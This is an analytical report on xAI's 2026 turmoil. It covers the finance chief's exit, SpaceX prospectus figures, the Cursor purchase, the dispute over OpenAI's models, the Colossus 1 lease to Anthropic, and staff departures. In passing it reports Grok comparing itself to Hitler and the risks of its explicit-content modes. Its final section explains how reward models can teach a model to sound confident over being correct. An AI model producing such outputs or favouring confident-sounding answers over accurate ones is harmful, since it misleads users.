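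Musk and his finance chief spoke instead about how much computing capacity SpaceX had. Its AI computers were rated at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, up from 1 gigawatt three months earlier, and the company expected more than 2 by the end of the year. But Musk said that the share used to train Grok would shrink to perhaps 10 percent, while far more would go to running finished models and to customers such as Anthropic, which leased Colossus 1. These customers could run their own software, so low MFU in xAI's training software wouldn't waste the computers they rented. It would matter more than before for training Grok, where raising MFU from 11 to 40 percent would help as much as having 3.6 times as many GPUs.

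## The finance chief leaves before the SpaceX share sale

While Nicolls was reorganizing the engineers, xAI lost its finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, who had held the job for six months. Babu writes in *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports* that The Information broke the news on Thursday 9 April 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, and described his exit as part of a broader wave of senior departures. That Monday, SpaceX had briefed its bankers on its plan to sell shares to the public, which meant investors would soon be studying xAI's finances.

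### An ally from the Twitter purchase

Armstrong became Morgan Stanley's global head of technology mergers and acquisitions in 2015 and advised Musk on the purchase of Twitter in 2022. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, reported in October 2025 that Armstrong was a senior adviser at the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, when Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

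That month Musk put Armstrong in charge of finance at both xAI and X, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025), which cited the *Financial Times*. The two businesses had merged in March 2025 but kept separate finance chiefs. Armstrong replaced Mahmoud Reza Banki at X and took over the xAI post that Mike Liberatore had left in late July.

X needed to recover from losing advertisers who left after Musk relaxed its content rules. xAI needed someone to raise money, since it was spending roughly $1 billion a month. Shawn Cole, who runs the executive search firm Cowen Partners, told CFO Dive to expect "large-scale fundraising" and "balance-sheet cleanup at X". An investment banker was an obvious choice for the fundraising, but less so for X, which needed advertisers more than deals.

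The merger with SpaceX then changed Armstrong's job from running the finances of an independent company to running those of a division. By February 2026 he was reporting to Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief.

### Instability or a redundant post?

Nobody has publicly established why Armstrong left. xAI did not respond to questions from Reuters or CFO Dive, and neither outlet reported whether he had resigned or been dismissed. An organization chart dated 7 May in *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) again listed the departure. The chart also comes from The Information, so it isn't independent confirmation, but the outlet evidently stood by its story a month later.

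One interpretation is that Armstrong's exit was another result of instability at xAI. He was the second xAI finance chief to leave in under nine months. The first, Liberatore, had joined in April 2025 after almost nine years at Airbnb, and had also worked at Intel, eBay and PayPal. He reportedly helped xAI raise $10 billion and expand its data centers before leaving after about three months, and he soon joined OpenAI. His reasons for leaving were unknown when Estrada (2025) wrote *The exit of Elon Musk’s xAI CFO is the latest example*.

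Michael Morris, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that turnover among Musk's direct reports at Tesla was 44 percent, against about 9 percent at Meta, Amazon and Netflix. He thought many executives left because they didn't want to become the "fall guy" when a new project ran into trouble with regulators. That motive fits Armstrong poorly, because he had reported since at least February to Johnsen, who would have to answer for the accounts as finance chief of the company selling the shares.

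The other interpretation is that SpaceX no longer needed Armstrong's post. A company going public presents one set of accounts, and investors expect one finance chief to explain them. In September 2025, X and SpaceX each had a finance chief and xAI was looking for one. Armstrong's appointment combined two of the three posts, and the merger put the combined post under Johnsen. Fundraising had also moved to SpaceX, which would now raise the money by selling its own shares. Morningstar counted 23 banks working on the sale, so Johnsen had plenty of help with dealmaking.

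Cole leaned toward this view. In April he told CFO Dive that Armstrong might always have been "more of a transitional hire than a long-term finance operator", and that xAI's finance job could be turning into a divisional role focused on reporting and preparing for the listing. Cole was commenting from outside the company, but his account fits what he said in October, when he linked the choice of a banker to xAI's need for capital.

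Armstrong's shrinking role probably explains his departure better than a quarrel would, because a senior dealmaker had little reason to stay in a job with few deals. But it doesn't explain the timing. If xAI now needed a finance chief who was good at reporting and controls, it would have been wise for SpaceX to have a successor ready, and xAI did not tell CFO Dive whether it had one. Two more months of Armstrong's help would also have been useful, because he knew the books of both xAI and X, which SpaceX had to combine with its own before the June listing.

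### The accounts he left

The day after the news about Armstrong, The Information's *SpaceX's $5B Loss, OpenAI Stargate Shakeup* (2026) discussed internal figures showing a SpaceX loss of about $5 billion, driven by spending at xAI. SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May put the 2025 net loss at $4.9 billion and gave outsiders their first detailed look at the AI segment. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the last row is for the segment that contains Starlink.

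| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| AI research and development | 1,176 | 5,064 | 908 | 2,379 |
| Other AI costs | 3,005 | 4,492 | 755 | 908 |
| AI operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |
| AI capital spending | 5,633 | 12,727 | 2,567 | 7,723 |
| Connectivity operating profit | 2,006 | 4,423 | 1,033 | 1,188 |

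The AI segment had costs of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $4 by the first quarter of 2026. Most of the increase was in research and development, which is mainly the cost of training Grok.

Capital spending pays for things that last, such as chips and buildings. The company spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, and each year's portion is called depreciation. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the segment's research costs rose by $1.47 billion, of which $908 million was depreciation on GPUs. Cloud computing and data centers added $301 million, and employees $262 million. The segment spent $7.7 billion on equipment in the first quarter of 2026, about 60 percent of what it had spent in all of 2025. Depreciation on those purchases would add to its costs for years, however little training xAI got out of the chips, so an MFU of around 11 percent was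 also a financial problem.

Revenue grew much more slowly. It came mainly from advertising on X, subscriptions to X and Grok, and licenses to use X's data. SpaceX explained the changes this way, again in millions of dollars:

| Source of AI revenue | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Change, first quarter 2025 to first quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +116 | −100 |
| Subscriptions | +365 | +177 |
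| Data licensing | +88 | +12 |
| Everything else | +12 | +2 |
| Total | +581 | +91 |

"Everything else" is the total minus the three named sources, and it includes the fees developers pay to use Grok in their own software. Some sales to businesses may appear under subscriptions, so the row may not capture all of xAI's corporate business. Even so, it grew by only $2 million in a year, although xAI had been trying hard to sell its models to programmers. SpaceX acknowledged that it had a limited number of AI customers compared with some competitors.

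Advertising was the more immediate disappointment. SpaceX blamed the $100 million decline on a rebuild of X's advertising system, which it said had hurt sales temporarily. The whole segment had revenue of $727 million in the first quarter of 2025, so advertising must have fallen by about 14 percent or more. The decline came in the last full quarter for Armstrong, whom Musk had hired partly to restore X's finances. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), xAI and X together had about a third less revenue in that quarter than Twitter alone had in the quarter before Musk took over.

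Subscriptions were doing better. Paying subscribers rose from 4.9 million at the end of December to 6.3 million at the end of March, and those paying specifically for Grok roughly doubled, from 0.9 million to 1.9 million. The March figure includes a plan, SuperGrok Lite, that the December figure does not. If that plan was cheaper, as its name suggests, revenue probably grew less than the number of subscribers. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users of AI on Grok or X, so at most about 1 percent of them were paying.

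Starlink's profit would have covered the AI segment's operating loss in 2024, with $445 million left over. It would have covered 70 percent of the loss in 2025 and 48 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Starlink was still growing, though increasingly through cheaper plans and new countries. Its average monthly revenue per subscriber had fallen from $86 to $66 in a year. Starlink's profit rose by 15 percent over that year, while the AI segment's operating loss rose by 164 percent.

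In the first quarter, SpaceX as a whole took in $1 billion in cash from its operations and spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings, three-quarters of it for AI. Its cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion. But its current assets, which include cash and short-term investments, fell by only $1.2 billion, so SpaceX had probably moved much of the money into investments it could sell quickly. It had also borrowed heavily, and owed $29.1 billion by the end of March.

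The figures help explain why Armstrong's job shrank. At the first-quarter rate, the AI segment would need about $31 billion a year for equipment, more than twice what xAI had raised from its founding to early 2025. Only fundraising on the scale of SpaceX's share sale could supply that much for long. The figures are little evidence of how well Armstrong did his job, since he didn't decide to fill Colossus 2 with chips.

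### What SpaceX told investors about the risks

In the amended prospectus of 1 June, SpaceX acknowledged that a tight labor market had made it harder to recruit engineers, particularly for the AI segment, and that continued turnover might hurt morale. None of its key employees had a fixed-term contract. SpaceX was still setting up a management team, an organizational structure and suitable controls at xAI, and wrote that "many of these steps are not yet complete".

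SpaceX listed "leadership turnover" among the problems that its AI projects might experience, although the finance chief and every co-founder except Musk had already left. It described the recent reorganizations as "consistent with the maturation process of rapidly scaling AI platforms".

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, objected to this in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 16 June, four days after the shares began trading. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported SOC's complaint that the filing mentioned neither the co-founders' exits nor Musk's March post about rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors against buying them, but it still had a point. Professional investors would have known about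 the departures from the news, but SpaceX planned to sell a large portion of the shares to ordinary people, who might reasonably have expected to find such a basic fact in the prospectus.

SOC also asked why SpaceX had not discussed testing xAI's assets for impairment, a fall in value large enough that a company must record it in its accounts. This part of the complaint is weaker because Musk controlled both companies before the merger, and in such cases under US accounting rules the buyer generally keeps the old book values instead of recording the purchase price. SpaceX's total assets at the end of March were $102 billion, so xAI wasn't on its books at $250 billion. An impairment test would mostly have covered assets such as data centers and chips, which don't lose their value because researchers resign.

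The warning about financial controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, is more relevant to Armstrong's exit. SpaceX said its controls did not yet meet all the standards for a public company. It had found deficiencies and could not rule out a "material weakness", a flaw serious enough to let a significant error through. Newly listed companies often give such warnings, and SpaceX would not have to publish a formal assessment until its second annual report. But it was also absorbing two businesses that had been through three finance chiefs between them in a year, which probably made the work harder.

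SpaceX also warned investors about xAI's products and power supply. It said Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode increased the risk of explicit or exploitative content, and that authorities in several countries were investigating sexualized images made with its AI. In February the Irish Data Protection Commission had opened a large inquiry into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's. In Mississippi, opponents had threatened or filed lawsuits over the gas turbines in Southaven. SpaceX now had permits for the turbines, but if a court canceled the permits, the data centers could lose power.

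SpaceX also described itself as "highly dependent" on Musk in the original May version of its filing, which Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) quoted. The company had no insurance on his life, and he was also running Tesla and involved in Neuralink and the Boring Company, his tunneling business. The warning was mostly about losing him or getting less of his time, but more of his attention had also been a risk at xAI, where it brought frequent reorganizations and firings in 2025. New shareholders could do little about either problem because Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the sale, through shares with ten votes each, and only the holders of those shares could remove him.

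## The purchase of Cursor and the lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic

Within four weeks of Nicolls's memo, SpaceX made two large deals related to xAI's problems. On 21 April 2026 it obtained the right to buy Cursor, whose code editor was popular with the developers xAI had failed to win over. On 6 May it announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, the older of xAI's two data-center complexes.

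### What Cursor makes and why its data is valuable

Anysphere, a San Francisco company that does business as Cursor, makes an AI code editor. Programmers can write code in it themselves or ask a model to explain code, finish a line or make a change across many files. Cursor offers models from several developers, including OpenAI.

A professional programmer's work with the editor leaves a detailed record. When the programmer asks a model to fix a bug, the record contains the request, the code as it stood, the model's proposed fix, and whether the programmer accepted it, rejected it or rewrote part of it. The programmer then runs the tests and, if they fail, asks again.

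SpaceX told investors that it expected such data, including prompts, rounds of revision and decisions about how to structure software, to improve Grok. In post-training, a change that the programmer kept can serve as an example of a good answer. A rejected change paired with the programmer's own version can teach the model which is better. A real bug and the tests that catch it can become a reinforcement learning exercise that engineers would otherwise have to invent. Cursor had plenty of this data, while poor training data had reportedly held back xAI's own coding tools.

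Some of the data is unusable, because programmers in a hurry accept code that later turns out to be wrong, and many companies don't let their suppliers train models on private code. Still, xAI could hardly have collected similar data by itself, because few professionals used its coding tools. The day after the Cursor deal, Bloomberg reported that even some of xAI's own staff were writing code with Claude. Its sources were anonymous, and it described the employees only as "certain staffers", so the practice may not have been widespread. But the Grok team could have learned where its own model failed from every task an xAI engineer gave to Claude.

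### A purchase that was expensive to refuse

Under the April agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the agreement as part of an effort to catch up in coding tools. Nusca's *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (2026) treated it as a $10 billion collaboration that might lead to a purchase.

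The terms in SpaceX's prospectus made the purchase much more likely. Under one contract, SpaceX agreed to give Cursor time on its GPUs and work with it on improving existing models, including Grok. Another gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor. If SpaceX gave up that right, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. Once its shares were listed in June, SpaceX would have to pay that sum in cash, whereas it would pay for Cursor entirely in new shares.

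The $60 billion price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor five months earlier. *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) estimated that SpaceX would pay 20 to 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue and that existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by about 3.5 percent. That multiple implies revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion a year, compared with $3.2 billion in 2025 for xAI and X combined. Cursor's profits were not public. It had $2.7 billion in cash and about $550 million in liabilities at the end of its fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026), so nearly all of the price was for its customers, staff, data and prospects.

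Tully saw the deal as a warning that SpaceX would use "vastly overvalued shares" to buy expensive companies. But Cursor's owners were paid entirely in shares, so they took much of the risk that the shares were overvalued. SpaceX's existing shareholders would lose most if the market had priced SpaceX correctly and Cursor stopped growing. Cursor's growth could easily stop, because developers can change tools in an afternoon.

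SpaceX exercised its right to buy Cursor on 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a statement from Cursor's lawyers. The purchase closed on 14 August. MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reported that Cursor's shareholders received about 389.29 million SpaceX shares, or roughly $154 of Cursor's price per share. The contract set this share price as an average over the seven trading days before the closing, an outside check that the xAI merger had lacked. At the June share sale price of $135 given by Tully, SpaceX would have issued about 444 million shares, so the rise in its stock reduced the cost to existing shareholders by about 12 percent.

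By the time the deal closed, SpaceX and Cursor had already released a first joint model, Grok 4.5.

### OpenAI withdraws its models, then restores them

On 28 August, two weeks after the closing, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice OpenAI's contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep the models it had, but OpenAI would not provide new ones. OpenAI was about to release a more powerful model, Astra, and said this gave it greater responsibility for how customers used its technology.

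OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. He was referring to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. It is a cheap way to catch up, and OpenAI's terms forbid it. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, so it had to decide quickly.

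The worry was reasonable, because the records that made Cursor attractive to SpaceX include the answers from whichever model the programmer was using. If Grok were trained on sessions with an OpenAI model, it would learn partly from the programmer and partly from OpenAI's model. The two are difficult to separate, since a programmer's final code often contains most of what the model wrote.

Rivalry probably played a part too. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* called the decision an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman. OpenAI's Codex also competes with Cursor for the same programmers. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept supplying Cursor after it began selling Codex, and decided to pull its models only after Cursor had a new owner.

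The threatened cutoff would have inconvenienced Cursor's customers, but it was less drastic than the headlines suggested. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys (the codes that connect a program to a customer's account), paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices. On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline.

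On 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build, which now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), the deal would also bring Astra to more developers and businesses. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies had made it possible.

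The announcement didn't explain those protections. If SpaceX can't train Grok on sessions that involve OpenAI's models, it has lost part of the data it paid for. It may still have made the right choice, since an editor that offered only Grok would probably drive away programmers who prefer other models, and SpaceX would lose all of their data.

### What Anthropic rented

The companies disclosed the terms of the Anthropic lease in stages.

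| Date, 2026 | Document | Capacity | Price | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Both companies' announcements | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs | Not given | Not given |
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | Capacity across both Colossus sites, amount not given | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in May and June 2026 | Either side can give 90 days' notice |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs at both sites | Same | Same, but only after the first three months |

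Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. xAI's statement, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), which appears under the company's later name, SpaceXAI, described the chips as a mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s.

Anthropic ended up renting 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has 220,000 of them, so the other 105,000 or so must be in Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) called the agreement "an expanded deal", which suggests that the companies added the second site after their first announcement. The full rent is about $3,850 per GPU per month, or a little over $5 an hour.

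Anthropic would pay the $45 billion in that headline if the lease ran until May 2029, which neither side has promised. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reported that Musk, in posts on X, called it a "180-day lease" that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. The 180 days seem to be the initial three months plus one notice period. If so, Anthropic had committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure, and somewhat less after the discount for May and June.

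An investor who counted on three years of rent was taking a considerable risk. SpaceX disclosed the lease's notice period in the first version of its prospectus, and Musk warned that the lease might continue at a lower price or end.

Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. SpaceX rented out machines without gaining any right to learn from Claude, whereas it had bought Cursor largely for what it could learn.

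### Did xAI lease the site because it couldn't use it?

The lease became public within days of the report that xAI's training used only about 11 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity, and many people connected the two. King of Computer Media's *xAI’s Colossus 1 supercomputer was only running at 11% utilization* (2026) gave the simplest account, that xAI left 89 percent of its computing power idle until Anthropic ran the machines at full capacity.

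This version treats slow chips as idle ones. The article also listed 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, more than twice the actual number, and nobody has published a separate utilization figure for the site. Utilization would not necessarily have risen under Anthropic, which planned to use the site to serve Claude's subscribers. Inference usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does.

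A better version of the argument is that Grok had too few users to need all of Colossus 1. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the data center "ended up with capacity that Grok's user base never grew into". SpaceX's figures support him. At most about 1 percent of the monthly users of its AI paid for it, and sales to businesses had barely grown in a year. A company as short of computing as Anthropic would not have rented out a whole data center. Axios added that nobody outside xAI could tell how much of the 11 percent came from weak demand and how much from inefficient use of the chips.

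Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports Musk's explanation that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Much of the evidence supports this. SpaceX's prospectus says that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2, and Musk had said in April that seven models were training there at once. Colossus 1 was also poorly suited to a very large training run, because it had three kinds of chip from two generations, and the slowest chips in a coherent cluster hold up the rest. xAI was writing its new training program, in C, for a cluster of 220,000 identical GB300s. Older, mixed chips are much easier to use for inference, because answering a user's question usually takes only a few chips, and the groups of chips don't have to keep pace with one another.

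However, a move to Colossus 2 doesn't explain why Anthropic got capacity there as well. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, at first dismissed the idea that xAI was giving up on Grok, because it was keeping Colossus 2, the larger site, for itself. In June he added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too, and that Google had also rented some. SpaceX insisted that it still had enough to train Grok and serve its users. That may be true, but about 105,000 GPUs at its best site would have been useful for training if xAI could have used them efficiently.

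The rent is the strongest explanation for leasing so much. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment had the use of all its GPUs and brought in revenue of $818 million, including X's advertising. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* compared the rent with the segment's quarterly operating loss of $2.47 billion. That loss already included depreciation on the chips, so most of the rent would be extra profit. At first-quarter costs, it could have covered the loss and left more than $1 billion.

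The comparison is slightly unfair to xAI, because training a model is an investment whose return comes later. But the return depends on how well the training works, and at 11 percent utilization, each GPU that xAI kept was worth much less to it than to an efficient competitor. Poor training performance probably contributed to the lease by making the rent look better than using the GPUs for training.

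SpaceX also had reason to want the money soon. The announcement came two weeks before SpaceX published its prospectus and five weeks before its shares began trading. The lease let prospective shareholders see that its AI business, whose losses were growing much faster than its revenue, could rent out its computers at a good price even if Grok never caught up. Axios thought the lease would also spare SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down on unused chips. That is less convincing, because renters were easy to find, and a company doesn't normally have to write down chips it can rent out for billions of dollars.

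Musk said SpaceX asked for the short lease term because "we might need the compute back at some point". His account is self-serving, since it makes xAI sound like a company with big plans for its chips, but it is plausible. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it is unlikely to have insisted on a lease SpaceX could end so soon. If SpaceX had cared only about impressing investors, it would have wanted Anthropic to commit for as long as possible, so the listing probably influenced when SpaceX signed more than whether it did.

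xAI could have used Colossus 1 itself, but it had too few customers to fill the site with inference, and it had a better place to train. Anthropic could do much more with the chips and was willing to pay accordingly.

### Helping the rival that xAI was trying to catch

Anthropic's Claude Code was one of the two products that xAI most needed to match. Two weeks before the lease was announced, Musk's company had agreed to a deal worth up to $60 billion to improve its own product. The lease helped Anthropic make Claude Code more attractive. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limit for most paying customers and stopped lowering it at busy times for Pro and Max subscribers.

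Musk's attitude toward Anthropic changed just as abruptly. In February he called it "misanthropic" and evil, but in May he said he had met its senior leaders the week before and "was impressed".

Anthropic badly needed the chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times, and that the company had planned for 10. The company had imposed what Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) called "aggressive rate caps", which annoyed developers. SpaceX could deliver 300 megawatts in a month, sooner than Anthropic would get the capacity from its much larger agreements with other suppliers. Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the first of five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom would arrive in 2027.

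SpaceX could have held Anthropic back for perhaps half a year by refusing the lease. Those months mattered because developers were choosing their tools, and some frustrated users of Claude Code would have left. But few of them would have gone to Grok, which even some of xAI's own engineers avoided. OpenAI's Codex was the obvious alternative, so xAI would have given up more than a billion dollars a month largely for the benefit of OpenAI, which Musk was fighting in court at the time. Ben Pouladian, who researches technology markets, wrote on X, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". The feud helps explain why Musk was comfortable with Anthropic as a tenant, though the money alone was reason enough to accept the deal.

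Renting computers to a competitor is also common in AI. Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and have invested in it, while developing models of their own. But they have large cloud businesses, and as investors they gain when Anthropic does. SpaceX had only the rent and perhaps a future customer for its satellites. Anthropic "expressed interest" in developing several gigawatts of computing in orbit with SpaceX, which was useful publicity before the share sale, but Anthropic made no commitment to do so.

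The lease is harder to reconcile with the theory on which Musk had built xAI, that computing power would decide who led in AI. SpaceX was still telling investors this, so it should have kept the GPUs, or at least kept them away from a stronger competitor. But the theory holds only if a company can turn chips into good models about as well as its competitors can. SpaceX rented the GPUs out because xAI couldn't do that in the spring of 2026.

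Anthropic also took risks, evidently because it thought turning away paying customers would be worse. It was relying on a competitor that could take back 325,000 GPUs with three months' notice, and it was moving into a site with a bad reputation for pollution from its gas turbines. Willison thought signing up with this particular data center was "a really bad look" when AI data centers were already a heated political issue.

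## More departures and the end of xAI as a separate company, May to July 2026

Leaders began leaving Nicolls's new structure almost at once. By the time SpaceX's shares started trading on 12 June, the researcher he had chosen to run pre-training had almost certainly left, and so had the head of post-training. Musk filled more posts with managers from his other companies, and in May he announced that xAI would stop being a separate company.

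### What became of the April appointments

Shortly before the share sale, Bloomberg reported that xAI's pre-training team had fewer than five people, according to a summary of its article. The head of post-training had left, and so had a Mistral co-founder whom xAI had hired that year.

The Mistral co-founder is almost certainly Devendra Chaplot, whom Nicolls had put in charge of pre-training. FinTech Weekly had also called him a co-founder, probably wrongly, when he joined xAI in March. If it was Chaplot, he stayed for less than three months. The head of post-training was probably Aditya Gupta, who got the job in April, though it could have been Beibin Li, who ran the separate post-training team for Grok Code. Both people left between the second week of April and the listing, and it isn't publicly known who took over either job.

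TokenFeed, a news site that summarized reporting by TechCrunch and The Information, names Juntang Zhuang, not Chaplot, as the head of pre-training. It says Zhuang was the first to leave the team and most of the others followed. Zhuang may have run the group before Chaplot arrived, or managed it day to day under him. Earlier reports had given the same job to Manuel Kroiss or Guodong Zhang, so reporters had now described four people as running xAI's pre-training in 2026.

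TokenFeed also put the team at a handful of people, which supports Bloomberg's number. That is very few for a company that was training Grok 5. Four people taking turns to watch a training run around the clock would each spend 42 hours a week on it, leaving little time to design the next model. Other teams could do some of the work, since Daniel Dueri's engineers ran the cluster and Cursor had agreed to help improve Grok. But somebody still had to decide what data to use and how to build the model, and most of the people who had done that at xAI had left.

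It is less clear whether Aman Madaan left. According to TokenFeed, those who left included leaders in coding, Grok's voice feature and world models (which predict how a scene will change). Madaan led voice until April, but by May he was in charge of shared tools, so the description fits someone else better. TokenFeed doesn't name him, which is weak evidence that he stayed.

The image and video team lasted longer, but in November SpaceX laid off around 60 people, most of the staff behind Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu had taken charge of image and video training in April, but it is unclear whether they were still there. Musk also replaced several data-center managers in Jake Palmer's area, physical infrastructure, as The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*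 reported in September.

The April structure therefore lost the leaders of its two main stages of training within about two months. The losses also exposed a weakness in that structure. One pre-training team served all of Grok's language products, so all of them suffered when it emptied, whereas a product group that lost its researchers under Musk's February plan would mainly have hurt its own product. Keeping the pre-training team together should have been one of Nicolls's first priorities. The weakness isn't a good reason to go back to product groups, because several weak pre-training teams would have been no better.

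### More than 50 departures

In May, The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok, not counting the co-founders, had left since February through layoffs, firings and resignations. It cited several people who knew about the moves.

Meta had hired at least 11 of them and Thinking Machines Lab at least seven. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* adds that Anthropic had hired at least two former xAI employees that year, and that others had joined different AI labs or started companies. These three employers account for about 20 people, or at most 40 percent of the total.

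A few weeks after SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, The Information reported that Cursor employees had begun visiting xAI's offices to meet staff and discuss their work. More people left xAI after the visits, including in a round of cuts on a Friday. The cuts may have been unrelated to the visits, because xAI had been dismissing people since February. But another group of outsiders asking about their work was unlikely to reassure employees who had been through the reviews by SpaceX and Tesla managers in March.

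People who spoke to The Information blamed Musk's model-training deadlines, which they said were unrealistic and had led to cut corners on Grok. This complaint is more serious than one about long hours, because a team short of time can skip small-model experiments or data checks without anyone noticing for weeks. If the final model disappoints, the company has lost the time it tried to save and the money it spent on the run. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had a failed project to explain, but their account is consistent with Musk's habit of announcing dates that xAI then missed.

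Money was another reason. SpaceX regularly let employees sell shares they had fully earned, so researchers could cash some out before the listing. Meta and Thinking Machines also offered large pay packages, according to Stocktwits. But xAI could also pay well, so neither fact explains why people preferred those employers. The large offers probably worked because many people already wanted to leave.

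Some of those who remained, and others close to the company, wondered whether it was still committed to building leading models. The Colossus 1 lease and the Cursor deal made financial sense, but a researcher who had joined to build the world's best model could reasonably have concluded from them that the company's plans had changed.

On 9 June, three days before the listing, former engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, saying that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing TechCrunch, reported that Kim left in September 2025 after repeatedly criticizing the company for not making safety a priority in Grok's development. He was especially worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In the lawsuit, he cited Grok's comparison of itself to Hitler as proof that he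 was right.

Grok's behavior suggests that his worries were reasonable, but the case depends on why xAI dismissed him, which Grok's behavior doesn't show. Neither company had responded when ifeng published its article. The lawsuit came at an awkward time because xAI had no publicly known head of safety after Jimmy Ba left.

### More managers from Musk's other companies

Musk increasingly relied on people he already knew. An xAI organization chart reviewed by Bloomberg showed more than a dozen of his allies running engineering, product and finance, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Raid*. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, helped oversee operations, and Bret Johnsen, its finance chief, managed xAI's finances. With Nicolls in charge, SpaceX executives now held or shared most of the top jobs that an independent company would fill itself.

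Unlike new recruits, these managers had already worked for Musk, often for years, so his demands were unlikely to surprise them into leaving. Shotwell in particular had long experience of turning his ambitions into plans that engineers could carry out. But few of them had trained a language model, and xAI was losing the people who had. The managers it borrowed also had less time for Starlink or Tesla, which made money while xAI did not.

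On Monday 8 June, xAI told staff that Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had been at SpaceX since 2021, would take over the human data team from Diego Pasini. Bloomberg described Pasini as a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) says he had run the team throughout that time, but this is probably a misreading of Bloomberg's sentence.

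An accountant on the team might write a model answer to a tax question or choose the better of two answers from Grok. For reinforcement learning, the accountant can write a difficult problem and list the points that a correct answer must contain. Software then uses the list to score thousands of attempts.

Developers commonly use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that an expert prefers A is:

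1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a two-point lead for A gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to match the predictions to the experts' choices as closely as it can. The reward model can then grade far more answers than people could read, but it repeats the experts' mistakes across all of them. If tired annotators keep choosing answers that sound confident over correct ones, Grok learns to sound confident.

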